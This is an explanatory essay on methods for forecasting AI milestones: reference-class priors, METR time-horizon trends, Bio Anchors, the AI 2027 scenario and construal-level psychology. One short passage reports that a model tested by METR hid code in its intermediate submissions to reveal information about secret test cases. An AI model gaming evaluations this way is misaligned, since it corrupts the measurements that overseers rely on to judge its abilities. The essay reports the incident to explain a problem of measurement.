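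The formula also limits the ten-year probability to at most $10/80$, or 12.5%, the value it would give if $f$ were 1. News about AI can't raise this limit, because the person in isolation never hears any.

### Where the first-year chance comes from

Davidson chooses $f$ with the help of four reference classes. The last column below applies the formula to his values, with $n = 70$.

| Reference class | First-year chance $f$ | Chance in the next ten years |
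|---|---|---|
| Ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | 1/300 (conservative) or 1/50 (optimistic) | 2.6% or 7.8% |
| High-impact technologies that scientific fields were trying to build in 2020 | below 1/100 | below 5.6% |
| Developments that transformed work and society | below 1/130 | below 4.8% |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | about 1/170 | about 4.0% |

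He considers the class of ambitious technologies the most informative. He lists 11 successes of science and engineering, which took a median of 75 years. Because the list leaves out failed projects, his conservative estimate is only a 25% chance of success within 100 years of effort ($f = 1/300$). His optimistic estimate is a 50% chance within 50 years ($f = 1/50$). The threefold difference between 2.6% and 7.8% comes from these two estimates for the same class.

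The technologies under development in 2020 serve as a check on the method. If a forecaster gave the same high $f$ to every transformative technology being worked on, the forecasts would add up to more breakthroughs per decade than anyone expects. The class of transforming developments also limits the estimate, because AGI is only one of several possible developments of this kind. Its yearly chance should therefore be lower than the chance that at least one of them occurs that year, and Davidson counts only two in history. Mathematical conjectures have the best data, since researchers had already measured how long they stay open, but solving one is not much like building AGI.

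He settles on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his central value. He calls all four arguments fairly weak and thinks a reasonable person could differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more.

A commenter on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, an explainer of the framework, objects that there was never a clear-cut "first trial" that could have a probability. Davidson's defence is that the trials needn't be real. The formula amounts to a probability distribution over the total effort AGI might need, and he argues that other distributions, chosen with the same care, would give similar results. This addresses the mathematics, but the choice of $f$ still depends just as much on intuition.

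### Counting compute instead of years

A trial can be an increase in research or computing power instead of a calendar year. If researchers and computing power produce progress, a year in which both grow quickly should count for more than one in which they grow slowly. When Davidson counts increases in the total amount of AI research done so far, his central probability of AGI by 2036 rises from 4% to 8%, because the field has grown faster than research in general. When he counts increases in compute, the amount of calculation used to develop a system, the probability rises to 15%.

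His compute trial is a 1% increase in the largest amount of compute that anyone has used to develop an AI system. A tenfold increase contains about 231 such steps. He assumes that computing became eleven factors of ten cheaper between 1956 and 2020, while spending on the largest system rose from $1 to $4.6 million. Together these make roughly 4,100 failed trials. He also assumes that computing will become another hundred times cheaper by 2036. If the largest budget reaches $100 million, the 16 years contain about 770 further trials, and if it reaches $100 billion, about 1,470. (The counts are arithmetic on his assumptions.)

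Davidson then needs to estimate the chance of success per trial. OpenAI had found that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given score on ImageNet, an image recognition benchmark, 44-fold in seven years. The compute needed had thus halved about five and a half times while accumulated research roughly doubled, so Davidson treats one doubling of research as worth about five doublings of compute. With $f$ still at 1/300 per calendar year, he gets a 7% probability of AGI by 2036 for the smaller budget and 13% for the larger.

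Most of the remaining rise to 15% comes from ignoring old failures. He considers, among others, the hypothesis that AGI was impossible until developers could afford at least as much computation as a human brain does in two weeks. If so, the failures of the 1960s would not be evidence of how hard the problem is, and $n$ would be much smaller. He gives such late starting points half the weight in his compute estimate.

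Counting compute adds a measured trend to the base rate. This lets the forecast respond to something that has changed in AI, but it also makes the result depend on a forecast of prices and budgets.

Davidson's overall estimate, which mixes the three kinds of trial and reserves some probability for AGI being impossible, is 8% by 2036, with a range from 1% to 18%. His estimate for 2100 is 20%. The researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed gave a 50% chance of machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. That milestone is, if anything, harder than Davidson's. When asked about every occupation instead of every task, the researchers gave a much later date. They had evidence that Davidson deliberately excluded, so the difference alone doesn't show who is wrong.

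The drawback of excluding AI's progress from the forecast has since become clearer. Davidson calculated in advance that if AGI had not arrived by 2025, his central estimate of the probability of AGI by 2036 would fall from 8% to 4.6%, partly because fewer years would remain. His formula lowers the estimate by the same amount whether AI stood still in those years or improved enormously.

### One event, many classes

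Every event belongs to many classes, and past cases don't settle which one to use. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2026) quotes Philip Tetlock's example of forecasting in 2015 whether Greece would leave the eurozone. No country had ever left, but a forecaster could treat an exit as a failed negotiation, a state's withdrawal from an international agreement, or a forced currency conversion, and each class has its own base rate.

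This freedom lets people choose, knowingly or not, a reference class that suits their views. Using Davidson's calculations, someone who expects AGI soon can adopt the optimistic $f$ of 1/50, start counting in 2000, when computing power comparable to the brain's first became affordable, and get a 19% chance of AGI by 2036. A sceptic can start counting in 5000 BC, on the grounds that people have been trying to automate their work since society began, and get 0.2%.

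Some choices are better than others, though. Davidson points out that technology changed far more slowly in antiquity, so an ancient year shouldn't count as a full trial. When he weights the years by population, economic growth or technological progress, the almost seven thousand years before 1956 count as only 139 to 220 trials, and with $f = 1/300$ the probability returns to about 3%. Arguments about what makes cases similar can narrow the range, even when they can't identify a single class.

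Hanson has used another reference class, past demonstrations of AI. In his contribution to *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, he writes that impressive demonstrations have appeared in every decade since 1950, and that each time many people thought human-level AI was close. He was one of them in 1983, when he left graduate school to join the field. Judged by that record, a new demonstration is weak evidence that human-level AI is close, and he expects AGI no earlier than about 2150. But a technology that eventually works also has earlier demonstrations that came to nothing, so the record can't show whether the latest one is another false start.

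In an essay written in 2024 and reposted in 2026, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor place predictions on a spectrum according to how closely past cases resemble the one being predicted. Coin tosses are at one end. For car accidents, an insurer's estimate might vary by about 20% depending on which past data it uses, which is accurate enough for business. Geopolitical events such as a Greek exit are further along, and human extinction caused by AI is further still.

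Proposed reference classes for existential risk from AI include animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these bears on the main uncertainties, which are whether anyone can build superintelligent AI and whether people would lose control of it. They also find no reliable theory for deducing a probability, whereas astronomers can partly deduce the probability of an asteroid impact. They conclude that the published probabilities are too unreliable to guide policy.

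They argue that a government that restricts people's freedom because of a probability must be able to justify that probability to the public, which is a stricter standard than accuracy on average. They don't object to extinction forecasts as academic work, and think private decision makers may find them useful. They also accept that no event has a single correct reference class, and that human extinction from AI differs from other events only in degree. They favour numerical forecasts in general, and Narayanan advises the LEAP survey.

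So the argument doesn't carry over directly to AI milestones. An expert who finds base rates useless for extinction may still have a good one for next year's benchmark scores. Those scores are far closer to the car accident end of the spectrum, because researchers have watched many earlier benchmarks go from low scores to high ones. AGI is much further from that end, since the best reference class Davidson could find was a set of other technologies.

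In *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a product manager at the forecasting platform Metaculus responds to the essay, arguing that probabilities make forecasters accountable because a public record shows who predicts AI progress well. This is a good reason to assign probabilities to milestones. It is a weaker reason to assign them to extinction, because nobody will ever score those forecasts, and success at predicting benchmarks may be little evidence of skill at predicting extinction.

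### Averaging classes and adjusting from them

If no class is clearly right, a forecaster can use several. Davidson estimates $f$ separately for each class, weights each estimate by how relevant the class seems, and combines them. He hopes that several weak arguments together will rule out extreme values that one alone could not.

The forecaster can then adjust the weights to account for the years without AGI. Suppose a forecaster in 1956 gave equal weight to values of 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1000. Under these values, the formula gives a 12%, 61% and 94% chance, respectively, that AGI would not have arrived by 2020. The weights shift in proportion, to about 7%, 36% and 56%, which leaves little weight on the most optimistic value but does little to separate the other two. Davidson finds that the probability of AGI by 2036 is then 5.4%, compared with 9.5% with equal weights.

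Averaging across reference classes also requires choices. *AI Reference Classes* (Freitas Groff, 2023) combined and interpreted classes in different ways to estimate the chance that AGI will cause human extinction by 2070. The results ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, and even the means ranged from about 0.03% to 4%. For extinction, at least, averaging shifted much of the disagreement from which class to use to how to weight the classes.

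A track record would be a better source of weights than intuition. Davidson suggests collecting the technologies that people in 1920 expected to matter in the twentieth century and checking how well his method would have predicted them, but he lists this as future work. His framework offers a disciplined way to reason, but without such a test, it has no measured gain in accuracy.

Others would use the class only for a starting estimate, as Tetlock advises, and then adjust that estimate for what is known about AI. Davidson intends his figures to be used this way. How much the choice of class matters then depends on the strength of the other evidence. For example, if a forecaster sees hypothetical evidence that is ten times as likely if AGI is less than ten years away as if it isn't, Bayes' rule raises the ten-year probabilities of 2.6% and 7.8% to about 21% and 46%. If the evidence is a hundred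 times as likely, they rise to about 73% and 89%. Two experts who start from different classes will end up close together if the evidence is strong and they agree on its strength, but that agreement is hard to reach.

The adjustment can also lead an expert to count the same evidence twice, by picking a high $f$ because AI has lately attracted so much money and talent and then raising the result for the same reason. Davidson warns of a similar problem when he moves from counting years to counting researchers and compute, since a forecaster may have already allowed for their rapid growth.

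Forecasters may not need this kind of prior for many milestones. Davidson considers it of little use when people can measure what fraction of the way to a goal they have come and how fast they are moving, as with the number of transistors on a chip. AGI has no agreed measure of progress, but milestones defined by a benchmark score do.

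## The case for trends and detailed knowledge of AI

Where a benchmark tracks a capability, forecasters can see how fast scores have risen as well as how high they are. People who favour trends argue that the growth rate is the better guide. If a capability keeps doubling, past levels soon go out of date, and a forecaster who checks how often AI has managed a task of some difficulty will find no successes right up until the first one. Forecasters who closely follow the causes of growth, such as spending on computing power and better training methods, might also see a change of pace coming. Sarma and colleagues accept part of this argument. They think trends in computing power have real predictive value because they follow from hardware economics.

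METR's time horizons are the best-known example. In February 2025 the leading model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% time horizon of about 60 minutes, and METR's data since 2019 showed horizons doubling roughly every seven months. Extrapolating that trend nine months gives a horizon of about 2 hours 26 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months later, reached 5 hours 20 minutes. The trend forecast was less than half the true figure, but a forecast of no change would have been much further off. Beating that forecast is only weak evidence for using trends, though, because few defenders of base rates would have made it.

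### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's suite has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. METR pays skilled professionals to do many of the tasks against the clock and estimates the times for the rest. Each model then attempts each task several times. METR assumes that the chance of success falls smoothly as tasks get longer:

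$$p = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $t$ is the time a person needs for the task, and METR fits $h$ and $\beta$ to each model's results. When $t = h$, the chance of success is 50%, so $h$ is the 50% time horizon. The parameter $\beta$ controls how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. With $h$ at 12 hours and $\beta$ at 0.6, roughly the values for Claude Opus 4.6, the chance of success is 80% for tasks that take a person about 72 minutes.

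The horizon describes the difficulty of tasks the model can do, not how long it can work alone. Models usually finish tasks much faster than people do.

### Projecting a year ahead

If horizons double every $D$ days, a horizon of $h_0$ today becomes

$$h_0 \times 2^{d/D}$$

after $d$ days. METR (2026), in the January release of its current task suite, gives 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and three doubling times, depending on how far back the fit goes. The last two columns below are arithmetic on those figures, starting from the model's release in November 2025. A month of full-time work is about 167 hours.

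| Models in the fit | Doubling time | Horizon in November 2026 | Horizon reaches 167 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 19 hours | July 2028 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 37 hours | September 2027 |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 92 hours | February 2027 |

All three rows extend the same kind of curve from the same model, yet the highest projection is almost five times the lowest for November 2026 and would be about 22 times the lowest after two years. The starting point is uncertain too, since METR's 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes. This uncertainty matters about as much as the choice of window for a one-year forecast, but far less for longer ones.

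Choosing a window means choosing a reference class of periods of AI progress instead of other technologies. A forecaster who uses only the data since 2024 assumes that next year will resemble the period when companies began training models to reason at length. A forecaster who uses data going back to 2019 assumes that a fast stretch like this is part of a slower long-run pattern.

Detailed knowledge can inform this choice but may not settle it. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, has driven gains in coding and mathematics. If companies can keep expanding this training quickly, the 89-day figure may hold. If it already takes up much of their computing budget, they have less room to expand it, and growth may slow.

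The trend also depends on the choice of tasks. For models since 2023, METR's older suite gave a doubling time of 165 days, compared with 131 on the new one. The new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend steeper. METR considers the new suite better but thinks its tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty. With the older doubling time, the projection for November 2026 would be about 25 hours instead of 37.

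### When models outgrow the test

In March 2026, METR (2026) reported that correcting a mistake in its curve fitting had lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. On its own, a 20% cut delays a projected date by about a third of a doubling time, which is 29 days at the fastest pace in the table and 63 days at the slowest. But the correction affected earlier models less, so it also makes recent growth look a little slower.

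The same analysis shows how fragile the estimates become near the top of the suite, which has no task longer than 30 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes. When METR counted all the model's attempts at tasks under 15 minutes as successes, the estimate fell to 9 hours, even though the altered record was strictly better. Without the failures on easy tasks, the fitted curve could drop more steeply, so it crossed 50% at a shorter task length. Leaving out the tasks that METR has published lowered the horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) gives a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours for this model and concludes that the apparent acceleration of the preceding months might be a statistical artifact.

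In a January note on the method's limitations, METR (2026) argues that the long-run slope matters more than any single horizon. Whether GPT-2's horizon was half a second or three seconds has little effect on the slope of a line that runs from seconds to hours. This argument defends the 196-day figure well, but it is weaker for the 89-day figure, which depends on a few recent models over a much narrower range, so errors in the latest estimates can change the slope considerably.

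On 8 May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, and a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. All three projections for November 2026 are above 16 hours, so METR's task suite can't show which was right.

Newer models have also made individual results harder to interpret. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the estimate depended heavily on how METR treated the model's cheating. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a task's secret tests.

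METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. It adds tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, and Newsroom America reports that some capabilities are still growing exponentially. According to Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, recently put the strongest available models at 30 to 40 hours. If that figure refers to 50% success, it is close to the projection from the data since 2023. But Todd inferred it from Anthropic's internal capability index, so it is itself partly an extrapolation.

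### Bio Anchors

A fitted curve doesn't explain why horizons grow. Ajeya Cotra tried to forecast AGI from its causes in a 2020 report known as Bio Anchors. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* describes the method and looks back at how it did. It has four steps:

1. Estimate how much computation it would take to train AGI. Cotra took a weighted average of several guesses, one of which was that a system as capable as a person might need about as much computing capacity as a human brain.
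2. Forecast how much computation developers will be able to buy, based on their spending and its price.
3. Allow for better algorithms, which get more out of the same computation. Multiplying the two gives "effective compute".
4. Find the year when effective compute reaches the requirement.

The central date fell in the 2050s. According to Astral Codex Ten, this is no longer plausible because current forecasts mostly range from the late 2020s to the 2040s. But disagreement with other forecasts can't show that the date was wrong. Checking the forecast's inputs is a better test, since several years of data now exist for them.

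Cotra was right that more computation would drive progress. Her forecasts of spending growth and falling computing prices were also close, so she roughly predicted the boom in data centres. She left out the growing length of training runs and badly underestimated algorithmic progress. In her model, algorithmic efficiency improved by about 30% a year, whereas Epoch AI later estimated about 200%, a tripling each year.

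An error of this size compounds quickly. Suppose AGI needs a trillion times the effective compute of today's systems, and physical computation grows 3.6-fold a year, as Epoch AI estimates. With algorithms improving 1.3-fold a year, effective compute grows about 4.7-fold, and the trillionfold increase takes 18 years. With algorithms improving threefold, it takes about 12. (The trillion is an invented round number, and the calculation assumes constant growth.)

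Cotra estimated algorithmic progress mainly from the OpenAI study of image recognition that Davidson also used. The study implies an improvement of about 70% a year. Cotra lowered this rate because researchers can work directly on improving results on a narrow benchmark, but nobody could yet measure progress on training a transformative system. Later research found that algorithms improve faster on hard tasks, where more improvements remain to be found, and that the rate can differ tenfold between hard and easy tasks. The image task was easy, so Cotra should have raised the rate instead of lowering it.

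This mistake is a reference class problem inside a causal model. Cotra had identified algorithms as a cause of progress, but she still needed past cases to estimate their effect, and the study she relied on had six data points. She wrote at the time that she had spent less time on this part of the model than on any other main part. Setting out the causes separately lets a critic find the faulty input and replace it. Davidson later added the possibility that AI would speed up its own development, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043.

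### Grading AI 2027

The AI Futures Project erred in the opposite direction. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI automates coding and then advances to superintelligence during 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had defended the outside view in 2019, co-wrote it. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the scenario's first year with what happened.

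For each quantity, they estimated a pace multiplier, where 1 means progress on schedule and 0.5 means progress at half the predicted speed. For example, OpenAI was valued at $300 billion when the scenario came out, and the scenario had it reaching $500 billion in June 2025. It got there by October, after about six months instead of two, so by simple division the multiplier was about a third.

Combining the multipliers by category gave figures between 58% and 66%, and Lifland and Kokotajlo put the overall pace at roughly 65%. Counting every prediction separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but they consider that a worse indicator. In July 2026 they added that a preliminary analysis with more data put the pace at about 75%.

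The predictions' accuracy varied widely by measure. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The scenario predicted a score of 85% on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best model scored 74.5%. The forecasters judged most of their own qualitative predictions to be on schedule.

For 80% time horizons, the project's accuracy depends on which of its forecasts is assessed. Progress ran at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the project's April 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the project's published curve, which contained an error.

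At 65% of the predicted pace, the rise from automated coding to superintelligence would take place between late 2027 and mid-2029 instead of during 2027. At 75%, it would take place between roughly August 2027 and December 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo expect growth in computing power and staff to slow, and when they used their model to adjust for this, the 65% estimate moved to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

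Progress at 65% of the predicted pace means the scenario was about one and a half times too fast. Someone who had expected a third of the actual pace would have been off by a factor of three, so the grades don't show that a more cautious method would have done better. But close knowledge of AI didn't prevent these forecasters from making a consistent error, just as it hadn't kept Cotra from underestimating algorithms.

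### What defenders of base rates reply

After a year of work, Kahneman's curriculum team also had a measured rate of progress, but it was little help in predicting the years ahead. Defenders of the outside view see the same danger in AI trends. Many kinds of growth look exponential until they approach a limit. In the standard S-shaped curve, the growth rate falls in proportion to the share of the ceiling already reached. At a tenth of the ceiling, the rate is still 90% of its original value, and the difference would be hard to detect in measurements as noisy as METR's. METR prefers an exponential because it fits the record better than a straight line or a faster-than-exponential curve, and because METR has seen no sign of slowing. It rejects the S-shaped curve partly because small changes in the data would produce very different ceilings. This is a sensible reason not to fit one, but it also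 means the data can't rule out a nearby ceiling.

Progress can also speed up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on nearly three months of access to the company. According to Infobae's summary of the report in *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed around 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research but stressed how uncertain this estimate was. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the change. The disagreement matters for forecasting because faster research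 could speed up further research, whereas spending cannot keep accelerating indefinitely.

Some people who knew the field well did not expect this. Zvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year. Changes in the trend could greatly alter longer forecasts. METR notes that the AI Futures Project's model has a parameter for how much harder each successive doubling is, and that changing this parameter alone can move the arrival of a fully automated coder from 2028 to 2050. There is little data for estimating this parameter.

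The choice of tasks is a further problem. METR says that it mostly builds tasks that models can't yet do but may be able to do in a year or two, so its suite may favour capabilities that are about to improve. Its tasks also have to be easy to score automatically, and companies can train models on any task of that kind. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* adds that the tasks are contrived and that the human times come from a small, biased sample. Horizons can be very different in other domains, and METR found them 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by looking at the screen. In the November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful.

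The selection of tasks distorts estimates of time horizons more clearly than estimates of their growth rate. *WeirdML Time Horizons* applies METR's method to a different benchmark and estimates a horizon of about 38 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, three times METR's figure. Yet its doubling time since 2023 is about 146 days, within METR's confidence interval of 107 to 161 days for the same period. This agreement gives some support for extrapolating the trend, although both benchmarks could be biased towards tasks that are easy to score.

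Data from real work show a similar contrast. Naam calculates that at 80% success, AI handles research tasks of only about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, far below projections from benchmarks. He also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than those projections implied. But OpenAI's *Research acceleration* update from November estimates that agents succeeded on 23% of two-to-four-hour tasks in March and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks by October. Agents did better on tasks twice as long, so the horizon at these lower success rates more than doubled in seven months, assuming the mix of tasks stayed similar. A forecaster who extends either trend has to know which success rate the milestone requires.

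Another objection to detailed scenarios such as *AI 2027* is that each added detail is one more thing that has to come true, even though it makes the story easier to picture and often more convincing. If a scenario has ten steps, each with an 80% chance given the ones before it, the chance that all ten happen is about 11%. Psychologists call it the conjunction fallacy when people judge a combination of events to be more likely than one of those events alone. Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the predictions separately, which can't correct for this, because most of the parts may come true while the whole remains unlikely. By early 2026, neither treated the scenario's dates as his central forecast. Kokotajlo's median for full automation of coding was 2029, and Lifland's was in the early 2030s.

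## Construal manipulations and what they do to probability judgments

Detailed scenarios such as *AI 2027* can persuade people partly because they are easy to picture. Some psychologists think that any probability judgment depends partly on how abstractly a person is thinking at the time. If so, two experts with the same base rates and trend data could give different forecasts because one thinks of "machines doing research" and the other of a particular program submitting a paper. A short exercise before a survey that makes experts think more or less abstractly could then change their answers.

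A construal is the way a person pictures something, and its level is how abstract the picture is. *Construal-Level Theory of Psychological Distance* (Trope and Liberman, 2010) sets out construal-level theory, which holds that people picture things more abstractly the further those things are from their direct experience. Something can be distant because it lies far in the future, happens in another place, concerns someone unlike oneself, or is unlikely to happen. *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a friend's wedding. A year ahead, a guest thinks of well-dressed people celebrating a couple's love, but the day before, the guest thinks about what to wear and how to get from the hotel to the ceremony.

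Conversely, thinking abstractly about an event should make it seem more distant. Since unlikelihood counts as a kind of distance, abstract thinking should lower the probability a person assigns to the event.

### From flowers to credit-card offers

Researchers usually change construal with a short exercise. In *Thinking Concretely Increases the Perceived Likelihood of Risks*, Lermer, Streicher and colleagues (2016) showed people 30 words such as "flower". One group named a broader category for each (plant), and the other named an example (rose). Other exercises ask why or how someone does an activity. Kanten's example in *Looking at the World from a Distance* is reading a book, where the abstract answer is "learning" and the concrete one is "turning pages". Some studies instead change the distance in time by asking people to imagine the same activity tomorrow or next year.

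In *The Effect of Construal Level on Subjective Probability Estimates*, Wakslak and Trope (2008) tested how several of these manipulations affected a variety of probability judgments in a series of studies. For one question, participants read about a man called Jack looking through his mail and estimated how likely he was to get a credit-card offer. People in an abstract frame of mind gave lower probabilities than people in a concrete one.

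Wakslak and Trope found the effect even when the exercise was separate from the judgments and unrelated to their content, which rules out some simpler explanations. A detailed description of an event might raise its judged probability by giving people information or reminding them of similar cases, but naming a kind of flower gives people no information about Jack's mail and doesn't remind them of similar cases.

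Their explanation is that people usually know few details about unlikely events and so picture them abstractly. On this account, people then take abstract thinking as a sign that an event is unlikely, even when an unrelated exercise prompted it. *Seeing the Forest When Entry Is Unlikely* (Wakslak, Trope and colleagues, 2006) gave some support to the idea that people picture unlikely events abstractly. It found that people sorted objects into broader categories when they imagined using them in a situation that was unlikely to happen.

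Nothing in the question about Jack's mail points to a particular number, so a faint cue may influence the answer more than it would influence an AI expert who has just looked at a graph of benchmark scores. Jack is also fictional, so nobody can say whether the higher or the lower answers were more accurate.

### How long a task will take

Many AI forecasts are dates, which depend on how much work remains. Kanten's *The Effect of Construal Level on Predictions of Task Duration* reports five experiments on predictions of working time. Students estimated that a task would take up to 60% more hours when they imagined doing it in a year instead of soon. Differences in motivation or expected available time didn't explain this. Estimates also rose when the task was hypothetical instead of real, and after an abstract exercise unrelated to the task.

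Kanten thinks that units of time seem shorter to someone thinking abstractly, so a task appears to need more of them. In the fourth experiment, he asked students to mark a length on a line to represent one hour. Those who had done the abstract exercise marked shorter lengths.

People don't seem able to notice this effect in themselves. In a follow-up with Karl Halvor Teigen, students estimated how long they would need to type up fifty pages of an old handwritten diary, and again gave longer estimates when the task was further off. When other students tried to guess this result, those with little background in psychology had no consistent opinion, and second-year psychology students predicted the opposite.

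Kanten concedes that the theory could also have explained the opposite result, because an abstract picture leaves out steps and so might make a distant task seem simpler and quicker. David Armor and Aaron Sackett did find lower estimates for a scavenger hunt when it was hypothetical. These findings might be reconciled by a result in the abstract of *Reversals of task duration estimates*, which reports that thinking about how someone will do a task shortens estimates for simple tasks and lengthens them for complex ones. Automating AI research is far more complex than typing up a diary, so thinking about how it would be done may lengthen estimates.

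### Listing the parts

A more concrete description often lists an event's parts, and listing them can by itself change a probability judgment. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler studied this unpacking effect in 1994, in work that Wakslak (2012) cites in *The where and when of likely and unlikely events*. For example, "AI will solve one of the open Millennium Prize Problems" is a packed description, and naming each of the six problems unpacks it. Both descriptions cover the same event, but people tend to give the longer one a higher probability because the list reminds them of possibilities they had overlooked or not taken seriously.

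In a made-up example, a forecaster might give the packed question 10%, then give each of the six problems 3% when asked about them separately. If the six outcomes are independent, the chance of at least one solution is about 17%. The forecaster has to change something, but can't tell from the inconsistency which answer is better.

When people predict how long a task will take, the parts are usually steps. Kanten cites a 2004 study by Justin Kruger and Matt Evans in which listing the steps made people expect a task to take longer. Listing routes should therefore have the opposite effect on AI forecasts from listing steps. Experts may expect an automated programmer sooner if a survey lists five routes to it, any one of which would be enough, and later if it lists five obstacles that developers must overcome one after another. Both lists make the question more concrete, so comparing a short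 question with a detailed one wouldn't show whether construal or unpacking had changed the answers.

### What the theory implies for AI milestones

None of these studies asked about AI, so any prediction about AI milestones is an inference from the theory. The most direct prediction is that concrete thinking should raise probabilities. For the milestone of an AI system's first paper in a top mathematics journal, experts who first describe what the paper would contain should give a higher probability than experts who first describe what it would mean for mathematics. A fair test would then ask both groups the same question, since a more specific wording may also make the milestone easier or harder.

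The theory also implies that people think more abstractly about distant dates and so give lower probabilities. A forecaster's probability that a milestone arrives by 2050 would then be lower than their own beliefs imply. To be consistent, it must still be at least as high as their probability for 2030, because anything that arrives by 2030 has also arrived by 2050. Suppose an expert thinks a milestone has a 5% chance of arriving each year if it hasn't already arrived. The probability is then 23% over five years and 72% over 25. If the distant date led the expert to answer 60% for the longer period, the implied yearly chance would drop to about 3.6%.

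Other findings from the same research make even the direction of the effect uncertain. Kanten describes a 2006 study in which Marlone Henderson and colleagues showed students graphs of six years of data about a university, such as satisfaction with the food. The last year always broke the trend. Students who thought the data came from a university abroad gave a higher probability that the next year would return to the trend than students who thought the data came from their own. If distance makes people rely more on the general pattern, an expert who sees AI capabilities doubling steadily might give a higher probability for a distant date, while one who sees the milestone as a break with the past might give a lower one.

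People also seem to expect unlikely events to happen later. Wakslak asked 39 students to guess in which of ten rounds of poker a player had received a very common hand and a very rare one. They tended to put the rare hand in a later round, although each hand was equally likely to come up in any round. An expert with this intuition might give a late date to any milestone that seems unlikely. But if the chance is 5% every year, the first year is the most likely year of arrival. The probability that the milestone arrives in the twentieth year is about 1.9%, because it must not have arrived in the previous nineteen.

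If the result for complex tasks applies to AI, the same concrete exercise could make experts contradict themselves. They might raise their probability that a milestone will arrive by 2030 while also increasing their estimate of the remaining work.

### The large replications

The prediction about distant dates assumes that distance makes people think more abstractly and that abstract thinking lowers their probabilities. Researchers have tested the first assumption in large samples, mostly with a questionnaire that lists activities and offers two descriptions of each. For "locking a door", the choices are "putting a key in the lock" and "securing the house". A person's score is the number of abstract descriptions they choose.

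In 1998 Liberman and Trope gave 19 of these activities to 32 people, who imagined doing them either tomorrow or next year. Those who imagined next year chose more abstract descriptions, and the two groups' average scores differed by 0.92 standard deviations ($d = 0.92$). *The effects of psychological distance on abstraction* (Soderberg, Callahan and colleagues, 2015) combined 267 experiments on distance, abstraction and their consequences and found medium-sized effects.

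Alison Ledgerwood, one of Soderberg's co-authors, then helped run a larger test with a published analysis plan. In *Does temporal distance influence abstraction?*, Sánchez, Coleman and Ledgerwood had 485 students spend a minute imagining their lives either one day or one year ahead, then choose descriptions for 25 activities. The one-year group chose an average of 13.9 abstract descriptions and the one-day group 12.6 ($d$ = 0.276, 95% confidence interval 0.097 to 0.455). A randomly chosen student from the one-year group would score higher than one from the one-day group about 58% of the time, compared with 74% for the 1998 effect.

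Calderon and colleagues ran a much larger test, with 11,775 participants at 78 laboratories in 27 countries and regions. They randomly assigned each person to one of four experiments, and to either the near or the distant version of that experiment. A positive effect is in the direction the theory predicts.

| Kind of distance | Near and distant versions | Participants | Effect in the original study | Effect in 2026 (95% interval) |
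|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Tomorrow or next year | 2,941 | 0.92 | 0.08 (0.003 to 0.16) |
| Space | A new home close by or in a distant city | 2,973 | 0.55 | 0.04 (−0.03 to 0.11) |
| Social | A similar or a dissimilar person | 2,926 | No original | −0.27 (−0.34 to −0.19) |
| Likelihood | Likely or unlikely | 2,936 | No original | 0.03 (−0.05 to 0.11) |

Only the effect of time was in the predicted direction and distinguishable from zero, and it was less than a tenth the size of the original. The social effect was in the opposite direction from the prediction. The abstract and concrete descriptions also differed in how positive they sounded, and when Calderon and colleagues adjusted for this, the social effect fell to near zero (0.006, interval from −0.05 to 0.07). They also cite Maier and colleagues, who reanalyzed Soderberg's data and found that the average effect of distance on abstraction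 was near zero after correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results.

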